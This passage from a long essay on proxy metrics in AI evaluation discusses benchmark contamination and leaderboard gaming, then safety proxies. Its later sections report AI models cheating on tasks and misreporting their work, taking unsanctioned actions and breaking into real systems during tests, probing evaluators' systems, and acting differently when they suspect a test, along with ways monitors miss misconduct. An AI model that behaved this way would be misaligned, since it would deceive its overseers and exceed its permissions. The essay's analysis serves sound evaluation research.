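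The comparison also mixes test conditions, since Phan and colleagues tested models without tools, while Fable 5.2 had them. A model with a search engine can look up missing facts, and one that can run code can use it for long calculations. Whether this counts as ability depends on the claim. The score with tools is relevant to a chemist who always works with a search engine, but not to someone asking how much knowledge the model itself contains. Search can also raise the score without showing either knowledge or skill with tools, because the model may find a page that discusses the exam question.

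Even deciding which model produced an answer can be difficult. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that made it decline some science questions, and an evaluator could then pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or record a failure. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone and others measured what a user would get. Artificial Analysis took the second approach. On Humanity's Last Exam, refusals and fallbacks affected 9 per cent of tasks. If the older model got all of those right, Fable 5 itself earned only 44 of its 53 points. If the older model got none right and Fable 5 could have answered them all, Fable 5 would have scored 62 without the safeguards. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but the range is wider than the seven-point lead that made the result news.

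Nobody can tell from these scores alone how much of the 66-point rise came from ability, tools or test-specific effort. Running Fable 5.2 on the same questions without tools would isolate the effect of tools. Isolating test-specific effort would take new questions of the same difficulty that no developer had seen. The exam's makers have published a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent in Artificial Analysis's tests in October 2026. Refining the set helps with faulty questions, which can lead to correct answers being marked wrong. It helps much less with prior exposure if the questions come from the original exam.

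The best reason to credit most of the rise to ability and tools is what the models have done outside the exam. Anthropic reports that during testing Fable 5.2 and its sibling Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A model can't memorise the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. These successes are hand-picked, though, so they are good evidence of what the models can do but not of how often they do it.

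### Pressure on the scores

Developers have influenced public scores without changing the model. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical model turns these votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that the site let a small group of providers test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries.

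This is a regressional Goodhart effect in which the error comes from chance variation in the votes. In the study's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, which on the usual rating scale is equivalent to winning 64 per cent of the votes instead of half. Singh and colleagues then entered multiple private versions on the real site and confirmed that picking the best-scoring version raises the score even when the models are identical or nearly identical.

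Some of the 100 points may reflect real differences in quality. If scores are roughly normal, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions. A real developer's versions could differ that much because voters prefer some of them. Releasing the preferred version is ordinary product development, and the gain from doing so would persist in a second round of voting, while the gain from luck would not. Readers couldn't separate the two gains using the leaderboard, and competitors without private testing couldn't get either.

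#### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Contamination, in which a model has seen test questions or answers during training, is harder to avoid because it can happen unintentionally. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. AI developers came to report scores on it routinely when they announced models.

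OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It audited 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 59.4 per cent of them, the tests or the problem description had serious flaws.

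Some tests were too narrow. In one case, they called a function by a name that did not appear in the bug report, so a good fix that used another name failed. Others were too broad. One bug report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the hidden tests also checked whether two other faults had been fixed.

The 59.4 per cent amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If solving these requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6 per cent. The leading models were less than three points from that limit, so the benchmark had hardly any room left to measure improvement.

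Some models did have information that the problems didn't provide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only". The model's written reasoning mentioned that option and the software version that introduced it, details which appear in the release notes but not in the bug report. Those 31 problems make up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month gain in the best score. OpenAI doesn't claim that they caused the gain, but because their share is larger than the gain, it is hard to treat the gain as progress in programming.

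OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from an identification number alone.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in which coding benchmark the industry used, but it reported evidence of contamination in its own model as well as its competitors'. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI's recommended switch to SWE-bench Pro also seems reasonable. OpenAI's checks found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

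SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests, present from the start, lowered scores, while contamination raised them, so each problem partly hid the other. OpenAI reports that the benchmark gave a strong signal at first and lost it as models improved, as expected from a Goodhart effect. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen even if everyone acts in good faith, because researchers who keep the methods that do well on a popular benchmark end up with methods that suit it. Gao and colleagues found a similar divergence between proxy and target in controlled experiments with reward models.

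### Do the scores still mean something?

The usual defence of benchmarks is that their scores tend to correlate. Training on the answers to one test would raise a model's score on that test but not on the others, so a model that does well on dozens of them probably has some general capability. The ECI is based on this idea. It roughly agrees with METR's time horizon, which uses a different method, and this is some evidence in its favour.

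The defence works well against contamination of a single benchmark but less well against effort directed at benchmark-like problems in general, because short, self-contained questions with checkable answers make up a large share of all tests. Models could improve at this whole type of question, which would raise all the scores together. Four estimates of plastic waste similarly agreed because they shared a database. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. That would make those models look closer to the leading proprietary ones than they are.

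Correlation over time is also weak evidence for a proxy. Nearly every measure of AI has gone up since 2019, so nearly any two will correlate. A stricter analysis would compare models released around the same time. It would also check whether tests of unrelated abilities correlate less than tests of the same ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this second check to 56 benchmarks.

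The other defence is that models do real work, and the 2026 evidence for this is mixed. Epoch gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standard it applies to employees. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues add that all of those outputs would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted them.

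Both facts can be true because one serious mistake can spoil a piece of work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65 per cent of the time. It will meet all ten about 1 per cent of the time. If it meets each one 95 per cent of the time, it will meet all ten about 60 per cent of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models pass the easier ones first. Still, the example suggests that an average score could rise steadily for a long time before any of the work is good enough to use, and that the change could then be fairly sudden.

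That change has already happened for chart-making. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed the task from the evaluation and now partly automates it. When a small organisation that cares about its charts hands over some of that work, this is stronger evidence of capability than any score. But removing the tasks that models can do also makes the remaining set harder. If Epoch keeps doing this, its average could stay at 65 per cent for years while AI takes over more of the office's work.

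In November Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores. Hong reports that none met the employee standard. So the highest general capability score on record did not guarantee acceptable work at one research organisation. The test doesn't support a much broader conclusion, because Epoch's tasks are few and lean towards judgement and taste, where Hong and colleagues found models weakest.

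Fable 5.2 did better on other tests of realistic work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a commentary on the release, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Fable 5.2 gained little over the cheaper Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks but a lot on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. Opus 5.5 stayed ahead on two tests in which a judge grades the finished document. Readers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether Fable 5.2 is worth its higher price, depending on whether they looked only at the freelance projects or only at those two tests.

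Making a benchmark more realistic doesn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI's GDPval consists of work tasks that professionals wrote and graded, at considerable expense. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* uses it as an example of measuring what is easiest to measure, because models overtook it soon after its release without a matching change in people's jobs. Turning work into a test item usually means specifying what the worker should produce and supplying the files, but in many jobs, working out what to produce and which files to use is a large part of the work.

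Epoch is well placed to test how much its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) predicts. It could keep a fixed set of its own tasks, including those already solved, and record each new model's ECI score and the share of its outputs that staff accept without changes. If that share rose with the index over several generations of models, readers could use a score such as 174 to judge what work a model can do at Epoch. Other organisations would have to repeat the test with their own tasks before anyone could extend the result to work in general.

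## Proxy metrics for AI safety properties

Safety is harder to measure than capability because one success shows that a model can do a task, but no number of clean test runs shows that it will never misbehave. A safety score is usually a proxy for the absence of a behavior, such as deception or sabotage, in all the situations in which the model will be used after release. Testers can stage only a few of those situations, and the most important failures may be too rare to appear in them.

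Some failures may also appear only in deployment, when the model has real passwords and weeks of work to do. Evaluators can check a model's mathematical ability against an answer key, but they have no past case against which to check a test for the worst outcomes, such as a model escaping human control. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

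### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a team runs 1,000 independent trials and the model never misbehaves. The true failure rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the p that solves:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

If a model completes 1,000 test trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true failure rate is p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent. At any higher rate, a clean run of 1,000 would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. After n clean trials, the limit is about 3/n. A model that passes all 1,000 trials and then handles a million tasks a day could therefore still fail up to 3,000 times a day. It would take about 3 million clean trials to lower the limit to one in a million.

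The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. If the team wrote 20 scenarios and ran each one 50 times, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, then the team effectively ran only 20 independent trials, and the limit rises to 14 per cent. The limit also applies only to situations like the ones tested, so a thousand clean runs on office paperwork are no evidence about a model that manages a power grid.

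Incidents from 2026 give a rough idea of how rare a serious failure can be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them, or one in 47,000. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including any of the three. The search missed the batch of transcripts that contained the fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

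The rate was very different in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is about 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 11 to 35 per cent. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

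These two rates differ by a factor of nearly 10,000, but they don't contradict each other. They come from different models and tasks, and in Anthropic's four cases the model got online only because someone had misconfigured the test. Any estimate of how often Claude misbehaves therefore needs to specify the situation.

### Refusals, honesty and behaviour at work

Developers and evaluators use many safety proxies. These are three of the most common:

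| Proxy | What testers count | What it stands for | How the score could improve without the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Harmful requests that the model declines | People can't get dangerous help from it | The model learns to decline requests that look like the test's |
| Honesty or sycophancy score | True answers to misleading questions, or answers that don't bend to the user's opinion | The model says what it has reason to think is true | The model learns more facts, or disagrees with users whether or not they are right |
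| Misbehaviour in simulated workplaces | Runs in which the model cheats, lies or exceeds its permissions | How it will behave in a real job | The model recognises the staging, or the grader misses the misconduct |

A model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate, so the rate means little unless testers also check that the model answers harmless questions. Even if the model passes that check, a 99 per cent refusal rate offers less protection than it may appear to, because people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but trying repeatedly still raises the chance of success.

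AISI also measures how long its own experts need to find a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable. The time experts need is closer to what a developer wants to know than a refusal rate on a fixed list of requests, though it depends on the experts' skill.

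Some honesty scores measure only whether a model's answers are true. TruthfulQA, for example, tests models with 817 questions about common misconceptions. A model can score higher by learning more, without becoming less likely to state something it has the information to recognise as false.

Sycophancy tests count how often a model repeats the answer that the user seems to prefer. If the user is wrong on every question in the test, a model that always contradicts the user would get a perfect score. Testers could catch this by also including questions on which the user is right, where the same model would score very poorly.

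Tests in simulated workplaces come closest to measuring the behaviour that people worry about. Testers give the model tools, an assignment and some opportunity to misbehave, then count the runs in which it does. The count depends on the grader, human or automated. AISI describes its figures for cheating in its own evaluations as lower bounds because the automated monitor may miss some cheating.

The misconduct a monitor misses can also distort comparisons between models. If a monitor catches 80 per cent of misconduct and flags 8 runs in 100, about 10 runs involved misconduct. If the next model misbehaves just as often, but in ways the monitor catches only 40 per cent of the time, the monitor flags 4 runs and the new model looks twice as safe.

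*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 on an unfinished benchmark of tasks that offer a chance to cheat. The model cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, against about 30 per cent for the next best model, and hardly at all in most of the tasks. Going by the model's own account of its work, the remaining cases looked like grader errors. Closer inspection showed that the grader was right and that the model had misreported which numbers its code used. Anyone who had trusted the model's explanations over the grader would have published an even lower cheating rate. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

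### Safetywashing

Many safety scores go up when a model simply becomes more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how strong this tendency was in the models of the time. The title is the paper's term for passing off capability gains as progress on safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A figure of 100 per cent means the same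 order, zero means no relationship, and −100 per cent means the reverse order.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced models | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7 |
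| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in simulated decisions | 33.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safety rules | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. TruthfulQA and ETHICS correlated more strongly than that with general capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track capability.

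Their clearest example concerns calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a model that is right a share p of the time and always states the same confidence c, the score works out as:

Brier score = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term measures calibration. The second shrinks as a model approaches perfect accuracy. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always claims 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time but always claims 80 per cent confidence is badly calibrated, yet it scores 0.07, which is much better because lower scores are better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure based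 on the first term alone.

Developers sometimes misuse such scores even when a benchmark's designers have warned against it. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that give the model enough information to answer correctly. These serve as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that test for bias. Scores on the comparison questions had a correlation of 76.8 per cent with capability, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety metric.

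#### Objections to the study

A benchmark can correlate highly with capabilities and still be valid. If more capable models are more truthful, they should score higher on a valid test of truthfulness. Ren and colleagues accept this, and advise safety researchers to work on problems that won't go away as models improve. The correlation matters most for deciding who gets credit for a better score. A developer who trains a larger model and announces a better TruthfulQA score may have a more truthful model, but hasn't necessarily done any safety work.

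The study's treatment of negative correlations is less satisfying. Ren and colleagues class any correlation below 40 per cent as low, including one of −87.5 per cent. Developers can't pass off capability gains as safety on a benchmark with that correlation, because a stronger model scores worse on it. But the benchmark still mostly measures capability, in reverse, and the easiest way to improve the score would be to release a weaker model.

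The correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 per cent is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to nearly 70 per cent. Several of the models came from the same families, which adds to the uncertainty. The models also ranged from tiny to fairly large, and a wide range tends to raise correlations. Capability might explain much less of the difference in safety scores among the few leading models that a buyer would choose between.

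Ren and colleagues' data don't support their broadest claim, which is that alignment theory (the attempt to work out research priorities by reasoning from large-scale risks) is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. The data do show that benchmarks of human preference are poor measures of alignment, but many alignment theorists would probably agree with that.

Later evidence fits the study's finding that more capable models aren't automatically more resistant to jailbreaks. AISI measured a 40-fold improvement, which suggests that developers' deliberate work on safeguards was responsible. But the newer models were also more capable, so the comparison can't separate the effect of safeguards from that of capability.

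### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, threatens the validity of safety tests in particular. A model that recognises a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems, but it may be honest only while it thinks its honesty is being tested. Its score would then reflect its behaviour in tests but overstate its honesty elsewhere.

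Models could already tell tests from real use fairly well in 2025. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) evaluated models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. In June 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Neo Research had found the same ability in two leading Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

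By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had reported a much higher figure: in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the model considered the same possibility in its real work. If it did so 90 per cent of the time, its suspicion would hardly distinguish tests from real work, and it would have little reason to behave differently in the two. If it did so 5 per cent of the time, suspicion would be a very good sign of a test. Considering a possibility is also weaker than believing it, but testers may miss some suspicions because they can count only those they can see, usually in a model's written reasoning.

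This could become a bigger problem. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let people or other AI systems catch a model doing something undesirable, and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

#### What suspicion does to the arithmetic

Suppose, pessimistically, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96 per cent of trials. Only 40 of 1,000 trials would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If the model fails in none of those 40, the failure rate could still be as high as 7.2 per cent, about 24 times the 0.3 per cent that the team would have reported from all 1,000. More trials would help, but only one in 25 would be informative.

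The evidence on whether real models are like this is mixed. In one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but the rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The newer model therefore cheated somewhat less than the older one without the line, and far less with it.

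In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared safety tests with real use, looking at similar decisions models made when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often expressed a wrong idea of what the test was for. For example, a model that thinks the aim is to finish the task no matter what might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

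In a further test, telling the models only that the task was an evaluation had no significant effect on their success rate, but telling them its correct purpose or a wrong one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions.

This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned behaviour as well as testing and so revealed the test's purpose. A model's guess about what testers want seems likely to matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested. If so, evaluation awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is, and nobody can correct for it by assuming that it always makes models look better.

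A model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested. In the four incidents Anthropic described, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the systems they broke into were real. Because of this false description, behaviour that would have been harmless in a simulation hurt somebody.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Safety proxies matter most when a developer uses them to argue that a model is safe enough to use. The longest public example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It covers, among other risks, misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, points out that the previous rating was "very low".

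Anthropic builds its case from eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company supports this second claim with experience from earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and a direct assessment of how they behave.

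The four lines of support may share a weakness. If evaluation awareness makes the direct assessment too favourable, it may have biased assessments of earlier models in the same way, and therefore the experience that Anthropic draws on. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR, which developed the time horizon metric, published its assessment of this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

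Their reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve. A model that is safe because it can't do much damage becomes less safe as it gains capability, even if its behaviour on every alignment test stays the same. The conclusion therefore depends on measuring capability well, but even the hardest tests keep becoming too easy. According to the same blog commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests in the report's section on AI research by AI have already saturated, so they can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

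Jurkovic and colleagues also doubt that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This is the most serious criticism, because a reassuring result is only informative if the method would have given a different result in a dangerous case. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that the risk is high at 30 per cent. If the method gives a "low" result 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 80 per cent of the time when it is high, that result should reduce their estimate only to about 27 per cent. If the method gave a "low" result in just 10 per cent of high-risk cases, the same result should reduce the estimate to about 4 per cent.

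Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR states that it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report suggested to METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied, so someone who read only that version would have been too reassured.

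Cotra also argues that when companies report their models' results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. To check, outsiders would need to know what was in the training data as well as the scores.

### Measuring judgement about safety research

If AI development speeds up, developers may want models to do much of the safety research. They would then need to know whether a model can tell a promising research idea from a poor one, but there is no answer key for that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the preferences of experienced researchers as a substitute.

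The team started with 93 research proposals that people had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team discarded poor questions and added some of its own, leaving 45. The same model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to them. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and stated how confident they were.

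Before discussion, one researcher's preferences matched those of others 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise this figure, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement was higher only for judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with these 68 per cent of the time, but they made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

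Baig and colleagues therefore kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least 2 points, and used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the label 77 per cent of the time. This is a reasonable way to get a usable signal from noisy opinions, but it limits the benchmark to the clearest cases, and research managers also have to decide about unclear ones.

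The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 per cent of the time. That is only just outside the range that chance could produce, and all the other models were within it. Picking the best of 19 also makes a lucky score more likely. If none of the models had any relevant judgement, the chance that at least one would reach 60 per cent could be as high as about 40 per cent. However, luck is a poorer explanation for Fable 5's improvement from 48 to 60 per cent when it was allowed to reason for longer, and for its equal rise in a format where it scored one proposal at a time.

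Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. These results appear to meet Ren and colleagues' standard for a good safety benchmark, because more capable models don't automatically do better, but a very noisy benchmark would show the same pattern, and 92 pairs is a small sample.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, or about three of the 18 pairs.

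One experiment came close to producing a Goodhart effect. When Baig and colleagues gave the models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, some models scored higher, but their explanations showed that they often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A model that learned such rules well could match the labels without judging research any better, so the team left the examples out of the final benchmark.

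The labels are themselves a proxy, since researchers can agree on an idea that turns out to be useless. Anthropic argues in its blog post about the benchmark that human judgement has to serve as ground truth for work this hard to verify. A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The objection is fair, because the researchers had 90 minutes for each group of five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. A stronger test would fund both proposals in a few dozen pairs and compare the results a year later, but this would cost far more than asking for opinions.

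### What these tests are good for

The best argument for safety tests is that they find real faults. Nine bad runs out of 43 were enough to show that Mythos 5 would act outside its instructions under AISI's conditions, whatever the exact rate. A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, because one case proves that the behaviour is possible. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that OpenAI's testing also found further problems in September 2026, including fabricated information.

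Even some testing failures have been informative. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage. No one had designed a test for that behaviour, and it might have stayed unknown until a customer gave a model an impossible task.

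Tests can also compare versions of a model when the absolute number means little. If a grader misses the same share of misconduct in two models, the ratio of their scores is still correct. This is why the increase in the time AISI's experts need is useful even though nobody knows how long a determined criminal would take. The comparison fails if a source of error changes between versions, as evaluation awareness seems to have done between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. With peralice's added line, the ratio of the two models' cheating rates rose from less than two to more than seven.

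Evaluators can also combine tests with other methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which people search for bad behaviour. The company acknowledges that each method has limits. Combining them helps to the extent that their limits differ. For example, monitoring real work doesn't rely on staged scenarios, but it can only find failures that have already happened, and the monitor may miss some of them.

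Hsu and Arnesen's comparison shows why it helps to combine simulated tests with evidence from real use. A low score in a simulated workplace could mean that a model is careless or that it misunderstood the test, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Hsu and Arnesen checked the same kind of decision in real use and found that the models did better there than the tests had suggested. OpenAI has started to track the gap between test results and real use directly.

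## How far the comparison holds and which remedies carry over

The comparison between marine plastic and AI evaluation amounts to an argument:

1. People commit to a target before anyone can measure it.
2. They choose a stand-in largely because data for it exist.
3. The stand-in attracts effort, or people take it as reassurance.
4. The stand-in can improve when the target doesn't.
5. So a better score alone does not show success.

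The conclusion depends only on the step before it. The earlier steps explain how people come to rely on such a number and why that matters. This limits what we can learn about AI evaluation from marine plastic. Evidence about beaches can't show that a benchmark score can rise without any gain in ability, so each step needs separate evidence in each field.

| Step | Marine plastic | AI capabilities | AI safety |
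|---|---|---|---|
| Target fixed before it can be measured | Yes | Rarely | Yes, for some risks |
| Stand-in chosen because data exist | Mostly | Often | Less often |
| Stand-in attracts effort or reassures | Little sign of either | Intense effort | Mainly reassurance |
| Stand-in can improve without the target | Yes, in principle | Yes, in practice | Yes, in experiments |

### Testing each step

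Governments committed to target 14.1 before anyone could measure marine plastic, and they ruled out changing the wording. AI capabilities fit this pattern poorly, because no treaty obliges anyone to build a model that reasons, and a benchmark designer who finds "reasoning" too vague can immediately switch to a narrower word.

AI safety is closer to the ocean case. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides companies on following the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control over AI as one of four systemic risks they must assess. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined how good the evidence on that risk is. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three team members rated each study's construct validity,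 content validity and external validity (whether its results would hold outside the experiment), and settled disagreements by majority vote.

They judged six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. They judged situational awareness "weakly implausible" and autonomous replication "speculative", the latter because the only two studies pointed in opposite directions. No study had high external validity. Companies therefore have to assess a risk for which the published measures are weak, much as governments promised to reduce marine plastic when they couldn't measure it.

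Researchers measuring marine plastic and AI capabilities tend to use whatever data exist, which causes similar problems in both fields. Beach widths are missing from Ghana's clean-up records partly because volunteers did not keep the records for official statistics, and SWE-bench has unfair hidden tests partly because programmers did not write its bug reports for testing AI. Safety testers more often build their own scenarios and are limited mainly by what they can stage responsibly. For example, nobody should let a model try to copy itself across the internet to see whether it can. Uuk and colleagues suggest that high external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties for this reason.

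The evidence from marine plastic is weakest on the step about effort and reassurance. The *SDG indicator metadata* assumes that countries will use the data to make decisions, but Ghana's plans for its coastal policy are one of the few signs of this. AI scores attract plenty of effort, and developers also rely on them for reassurance. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that evaluation results inform the company's decisions about deployment and safety, so flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

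The same article contains good evidence that a capability score can rise for the wrong reasons. Leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI, which had recommended the benchmark in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then audited the tasks, estimated that about 30 per cent were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in July.

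A pass rate of 80.3 per cent is 587 tasks. OpenAI's AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks, which raises that minimum to 105. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes). Some passes on broken tasks may still reflect skill, but the score doesn't separate them from the rest.

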